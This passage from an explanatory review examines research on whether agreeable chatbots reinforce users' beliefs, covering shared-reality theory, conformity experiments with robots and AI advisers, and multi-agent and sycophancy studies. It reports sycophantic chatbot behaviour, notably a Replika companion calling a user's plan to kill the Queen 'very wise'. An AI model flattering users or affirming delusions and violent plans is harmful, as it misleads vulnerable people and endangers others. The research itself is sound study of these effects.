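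The philosopher Lucy Osler makes a related argument in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), which *Philosophy & Technology* published in 2026. She starts from the theory that thinking can be spread across a person and the tools he relies on, as when a man with memory loss keeps what he needs to know in a notebook. A chatbot can be a tool of this kind, storing and developing a user's ideas, but the user may also experience it as a conversation partner who confirms them. The chatbot then helps sustain a false belief that began with the user. Osler calls this hallucinating "with" AI, using "hallucinating" loosely to include delusions and other false beliefs.

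She points out that a chatbot often takes the user's version of events as its starting point. If she asks how to recover an inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, it suggests talking to her mother and hiring a lawyer. This advice assumes the vault is real without saying so.

Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow. He had told Sarai, his companion on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and told him it still loved him. Osler notes that people often don't act on their delusions, and speculates that Sarai's agreement helped lead Chail to act by making his belief feel shared. But Chail was psychotic and heard voices, and Sarai had also told him that the plan was viable. The case can't show whether he needed a shared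 reality, practical encouragement or neither to act.

This theory may not apply to chatbots. Echterhoff and colleagues say that copying can destroy the sense of a shared reality. In their example, a girl nods along to her favourite song and feels mocked when her brother imitates her, because he doesn't share her enjoyment. A chatbot that repeats whatever the user thinks might seem just as empty. Users may also see a chatbot as too unlike them to share a reality with. Schmalbach and colleagues describe earlier studies in which German participants slanted their descriptions for both Turkish and German listeners, but their memories shifted only after they had addressed a German.

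Echterhoff and colleagues' theory offers a reply to the first part of the objection, because it requires only that a person believe, even mistakenly, that someone else shares his view. This belief may not need to be conscious. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* cites research in which people responded to computers as if they were human while openly acknowledging that the computers were not.

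A shared reality might also help someone stand up to others. Capuano and Chekroun's review includes an experiment with 44 women, who conformed less to a majority if they had shared a momentary experience with someone else. This suggests an ally might help partly by making a person feel understood.

If this explanation is right, the worker should become surer only if he feels that the chatbot understands what he means, and the effect should disappear once he notices that it is copying him. Knowing that the chatbot had read his opinion before agreeing should not by itself change the effect, but it should cancel the effect if he is surer because he counts the agreement as a second opinion. His memory might also change. To test this, researchers could have people describe an ambiguous incident at work to a chatbot that either clearly understands their account or misunderstands it, and ask them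 a week later to recall what happened. If the chatbot has created a shared reality, the people whose accounts it understood should remember the incident more as they described it and less as it happened.

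## Experiments on whether people conform to AI

In the classic conformity experiments, the pressure came from other people, and a machine's opinion may not have the same influence. Researchers have tested this with computers, robots and AI advisers. Most of these experiments measured whether people go along with a machine that disagrees with them, so they provide only indirect evidence of how an agreeable chatbot could make someone more certain of their beliefs.

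### Computers that flatter and robots that disagree

In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them feedback. Some received praise they thought was sincere, some received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest received neutral feedback. People who knew the praise was unrelated to their performance still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than those who received neutral feedback, much like the people who thought the praise was sincere. Knowing that a machine's praise is meaningless may therefore not stop people from enjoying it. The experiment did not test whether people adopt a computer's opinions, because the computer gave only feedback on their work.

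Attempts to repeat Asch's experiment with robots gave conflicting results. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues found that adults conformed to a group of people who gave wrong answers about the lengths of lines, but not to a group of small humanoid robots. Children aged seven to nine did conform to the robots. In *Humans Conform to Robots* (2018), Nicole Salomons and colleagues used a game with no objectively correct answers. Adults who saw three robots' first answers changed their own to match 29% of the time, compared with 6% for adults who did not see the robots' answers. Many stopped conforming after the robots chose a wrong answer.

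The difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Adults can see for themselves which line is longer, so their only reason to copy a robot would be to fit in. In an ambiguous game, the robots might know something. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern across earlier studies, in which machines influenced people as sources of information but seldom because people wanted to be accepted. Judging the motives of the worker's colleagues is more like playing the ambiguous game than comparing lines.

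### AI advice as information and as social pressure

Zhong and colleagues tried to measure the two kinds of influence separately. They asked 60 Americans to imagine being an assistant physician deciding which of two bowel diseases a patient had. The patient's symptom pointed to the right disease two times in three. Participants also saw diagnoses from one to three advisers, some labelled as human clinicians and some as AI. The researchers told them that each adviser had separate information about the patient and was also right two times in three. Participants judged 52 cases and earned small bonuses for diagnosing correctly and for rating their confidence realistically.

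Participants chose a disease more often, and more confidently, as the evidence for it grew. The effect was similar with human and AI advisers, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign that the two have comparable informational influence. But their test could rule out only a large difference between them.

They then estimated how much weight participants gave to each kind of evidence, where 1 is the weight that Bayes' rule requires. Human advice had a weight of 1.00 and AI advice 0.87, so an AI's diagnosis multiplied participants' odds by about 1.8 when it should have doubled them. The participant's own evidence, the symptom, had a weight of 1.41. Participants trusted the symptom more than an equally accurate diagnosis from a human or an AI, so they were far from deferring to the advisers.

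Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap between human and AI advice to normative influence. That label is questionable, because participants saw only names and diagnoses in a fictional patient's record and had nobody to accept or reject them. They may have doubted that the AI was as accurate as the researchers said, or regarded several AI advisers as one source, a possibility Zhong and colleagues acknowledge.

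The cases most relevant to an agreeable chatbot are those in which advisers supported the participant's own evidence, the symptom. In these cases, participants followed the symptom 84% of the time when human advisers supported it and 78% of the time when AI advisers did. The table divides these cases by the number of advisers on each side. When human advisers supported the symptom, any opposing advisers were AI, and vice versa.

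| Advisers for and against the symptom | Confidence under Bayes' rule | Followed the symptom: human / AI support | Average confidence: human / AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for, two against | 50% | 69% / 57% | 59% / 54% |
| One for, one against | 67% | 87% / 81% | 71% / 67% |
| Two for, one against | 80% | 91% / 85% | 77% / 71% |
| Two for, none against | 89% | 89% / 89% | 80% / 81% |

Human support seems to have more effect than AI support in the first three rows, but the same pattern would appear if people merely gave less weight to an AI's objections. Only the last row shows support without opposition, which is what an agreeable chatbot normally gives, and there AI support had as much effect as human support. Zhong and colleagues suspect that confidence was already too high in these cases for a difference to appear, since more than half of the ratings were in the top tenth of the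 scale.

Participants were right to become more confident when the advisers agreed, because the researchers had told them the advisers had separate information. The experiment therefore shows that people treat an AI's agreement as a second opinion when they have good reason to, but not whether they would do the same with a chatbot that had read their opinion first.

In a second study, with 50 people, the advisers differed in accuracy, and participants saw each one's accuracy as a percentage. Either three human advisers disagreed with one AI adviser, or three AI advisers disagreed with one human. Participants followed the majority about 75% of the time when it was more accurate than the lone adviser and about 32% of the time when it was less accurate, whether the majority was human or AI. The preference for human advice disappeared, and participants gave human and AI advice the same weight,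 0.30.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the percentages drew attention away from who was giving the advice. But participants had also become much worse at using the evidence. They chose the more likely disease 68% of the time when its probability was 56%, and no more often when it was 99%. If people give little weight to any advice, a preference for one kind is harder to detect. A gap in the same proportion as before would have been only about 0.04, which could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

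### Loneliness and conformity to AI

Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) found the opposite preference in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*. They asked 354 adults in South Korea to make eight judgements, such as how many blue shapes were in a picture or how cautious a person in a photograph seemed. Participants then saw four opinions and could revise their answer. Everyone saw the same opinions, but half saw them next to ordinary Korean names and half next to the names and logos of well-known AI services.

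The researchers scored conformity by how much closer people moved to the average of the four opinions. Someone who began three points away and ended one point away would score 0.5, and someone who didn't move would score 0. Scores were about 0.06 higher when the opinions came from AI than when they came from people. They were also more than 0.1 higher for questions with measurable answers than for matters of interpretation. When the researchers compared AI with people separately for each kind of task, people clearly conformed more to AI only when counting shapes.

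The two experiments' results may differ because participants knew different things about the advisers. Zhong and colleagues stated the same accuracy for humans and AI. In the Korean experiment, participants had to guess the advisers' accuracy, and they could infer more from a famous AI service than from a stranger's name. However, ratings of how credible the opinions seemed explained little of the difference.

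In this experiment, the more excluded or lonely people felt in their lives, the less they conformed to AI. This contradicts the common assumption that lonely users are the most easily influenced by chatbots because they have the most to gain from a companion. Neither feeling was related to how much people conformed to human opinions, so the lonelier participants were not just more stubborn in general. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who feel excluded may see no prospect of acceptance from an AI and so have less reason to go along with it.

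The researchers measured exclusion and loneliness with questionnaires rather than making anyone feel excluded, so lonelier participants may have differed in other ways, such as having less experience with AI or less trust in companies. Participants also saw four brand names beside four numbers, which offer no companionship. A lonely person might ignore ChatGPT's estimate of somebody's arm length but still care a great deal about its answer to a question about his quarrel with his brother. The experiment measured movement towards other opinions, so it can't show whether lonely people become surer of their own opinions when an AI agrees with them.

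### Several AI agents that agree with one another

Some researchers have had people talk with several AI agents at once, much as Asch placed participants in a group. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had more than ninety people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. Everyone heard the same arguments in the same order, so only the number of agents differed.

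When the agents agreed with participants, participants' opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points on a six-point scale with five agents, 0.13 with three and 0.25 with one. Only the difference between five and three was statistically significant. If adding agents strengthened beliefs, three should have had more effect than one, so the result for five may be partly due to chance. The experiment also had no group that skipped the conversation, so it is unclear how much any of the agents contributed.

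When the agents disagreed with participants, three agents moved people further than one did, but five did not. Song and colleagues think five may have seemed too pushy. Participants reported more pressure to agree as the number of agents grew, and one compared the group to a high-school clique. They did not report treating a larger group as better informed, which may be sensible because five agents built on the same model don't provide five independent opinions.

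Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, varied whether agents supported or opposed a participant's view. Each of the 127 participants talked with three agents about one question of fact, such as whether koalas are bears, and one question of values. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant. In another, two agents supported the participant and one opposed them throughout. The third group started with the same split, but the two supporters later changed sides. Participants rated their opinion and confidence before the conversation and after each of its four rounds.

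On factual claims, opinions changed by the largest amount when all the agents objected, but not always in the agents' direction. Having two supporters didn't clearly protect a person's view. Lee and Lee's published coefficients imply that people with two supporters moved about 13 points away from their original position on a 100-point scale, compared with 12 points for people whom every agent opposed. But the third group moved only 3 points, even though it also started with two supporters and ended with every agent opposed. Differences of this size may therefore be mostly due to chance. On questions of value, opinions moved little in any group.

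Confidence rose by about 11 points on average across the experiment, and the rise was not reliably different when all the agents objected. A study of only people with supportive agents might therefore have mistakenly attributed the rise to the agents' agreement. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop paper in which Lee and Lee (2026) describe the same experiment, says that a majority "inflates confidence". That conclusion is based on the size of the changes in confidence, whether up or down.

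Participants' comments suggest why support may have counted for little. Some dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and considered the dissenter more independent. One said that the dissenter had quoted exact years and definitions. These people seem to have noticed that the supportive agents were repeating their own view and refused to treat that as a second opinion, although others rated the agents in this group as more trustworthy than agents who all disagreed. The comments call for some caution, because Lee and Lee quote one person from the group whose agents all disagreed who said that all the AIs shared their view.

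### One agreeable partner

Whether a chatbot's agreement raises users' trust may depend on how friendly it is. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Yuan Sun and Ting Wang had 224 people talk to a chatbot that either adapted its answers to their opinions or did not, and that was either friendly or more reserved. Adapting made the reserved chatbot seem more authentic, which raised people's trust in it, but it made the friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust.

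This fits the idea that people value agreement when they think it is sincere. A reserved adviser who agrees seems to have been persuaded, while a friendly one might agree with anybody. But trust in a chatbot is different from confidence in one's own belief, and a warmer tone did not significantly change that confidence in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) studied how people respond to an AI that exaggerates a human tendency. People saw sets of faces and judged whether each set was on average more happy or more sad. They chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. When new participants repeatedly saw this AI's answers, they went from choosing "sad" about 50% of the time to 56%. Exchanges with other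 people did not increase the bias in this way.

The experiment supports one part of the idea that a chatbot can shift users' views by stating them more strongly than the users do. An AI learned a small human bias and amplified it, and people moved towards the amplified version. But the AI learned the bias from one group and passed it to another that had almost no bias at the start, which is persuasion rather than reinforcement. The AI also did not adjust to each person. A chatbot that always expressed a slightly stronger view than the user's might have a greater effect, or the user might notice and stop moving towards it.

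*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* gives the best evidence on the effects of repeated agreement. In its longest study, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot. Those with the affirming chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one, and this feeling grew over time. Their certainty about their views did not grow and was not significantly higher than with the neutral chatbot.

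Participants felt more understood, but their certainty did not rise along with that feeling. This counts against the idea that a chatbot strengthens beliefs by creating a sense of shared reality. However, participants could choose from 16 topics, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. A chatbot might have more effect on the worker, who returns to the same suspicion every evening, if it remembered that suspicion.

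The experiments on quarrels by Cheng and colleagues compared agreement only with criticism, but a further study of 1,099 people included a neutral chatbot. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing the other person's perspective. This makes it more likely that the critical chatbot caused much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, though blaming the other person is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

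Agreement did affect how people felt about talking to other people. In another of the studies, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an affirming or neutral chatbot and then imagined raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations).

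Over the three weeks, people who used the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They did not spend less time with others. The researchers suggest that the affirming chatbot raised people's standards for their friends, since its users felt almost as well understood by it as by the people they knew. That explanation is based on correlations within the study. The difference in satisfaction is small, but it could affect people's beliefs if they stop raising a subject with friends who would have argued with them.

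Another 500 people had short conversations with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% preferred the affirming one. Those people were more likely than the others to say the chatbot they chose had understood them best. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Whether an AI can be an ally

None of these experiments tests the ally effect in a situation like the worker's, where his sister and friends tell him he is wrong and the chatbot supports him. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) comes closest, although both the allies and the opponents in it were AIs. Participants recruited in Japan judged 50 people from short profiles. Depending on the group, they predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would want to see a date again. They gave a first answer, read predictions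 and reasons from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

There were only two possible answers, so when a participant disagreed with most of the AIs, any AI outside the majority gave the same answer as the participant. The table shows how often participants who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| AIs against and for the participant | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
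|---|---|---|---|
| One against | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Two against, one for | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Three against, two for | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| Three against | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Four against, one for | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five against | 88% | 67% | 65% |

Simply counting votes would explain some of this. If the AIs are equally accurate and independent, one supporter cancels one opponent, so four against one should be as persuasive as three against none. But people switched less often with four against one. They also switched less often with two against one, or three against two, than with a single opponent. Support from one AI seems to have helped people hold out more than vote counting would predict, as the partner in Asch's experiments did.

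Support from one AI made people more likely to keep their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the income task with three AIs, people whose first answer was correct kept it 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% of the time when one AI supported them. People whose first answer was wrong kept it 10% of the time against a unanimous panel and 54% of the time with a supporter. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to how often people switched, so the effect of support did not depend on the AIs seeming human.

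The main weakness of Tsuchiya and Baba's study is that it did not randomize when the AIs disagreed. They disagreed over profiles with mixed evidence, where participants probably had better grounds for their first answers. The supporting AI also gave reasons, so it offered more than agreement. Participants' confidence fell slightly when a panel of three AIs was split and rose when it was unanimous. A supporting AI may therefore help people keep an answer without making them more confident in it.

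Zhong and colleagues found that people in the worker's position, with one AI supporter against two humans, kept to their own evidence 57% of the time. In the reverse case, with one human supporter against two AIs, they did so 69% of the time. Testing whether the AI supporter helped would require comparing the 57% with cases in which two humans objected and nobody agreed, but Zhong and colleagues left cases without a supporter out of this analysis.

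A direct test would first record participants' views on an ambiguous dispute, then have several other people disagree with half the participants, since an ally should matter mainly to those who face opposition. Participants would next talk to a chatbot that supported them, a chatbot that discussed something else, or a human supporter. For some, the supportive chatbot would later change sides or become unavailable, as the partner did in Asch's experiments. Neither the chatbot nor the human supporter should give new reasons, so that the experiment can separate the effect of having an ally from the effect of hearing a new argument.
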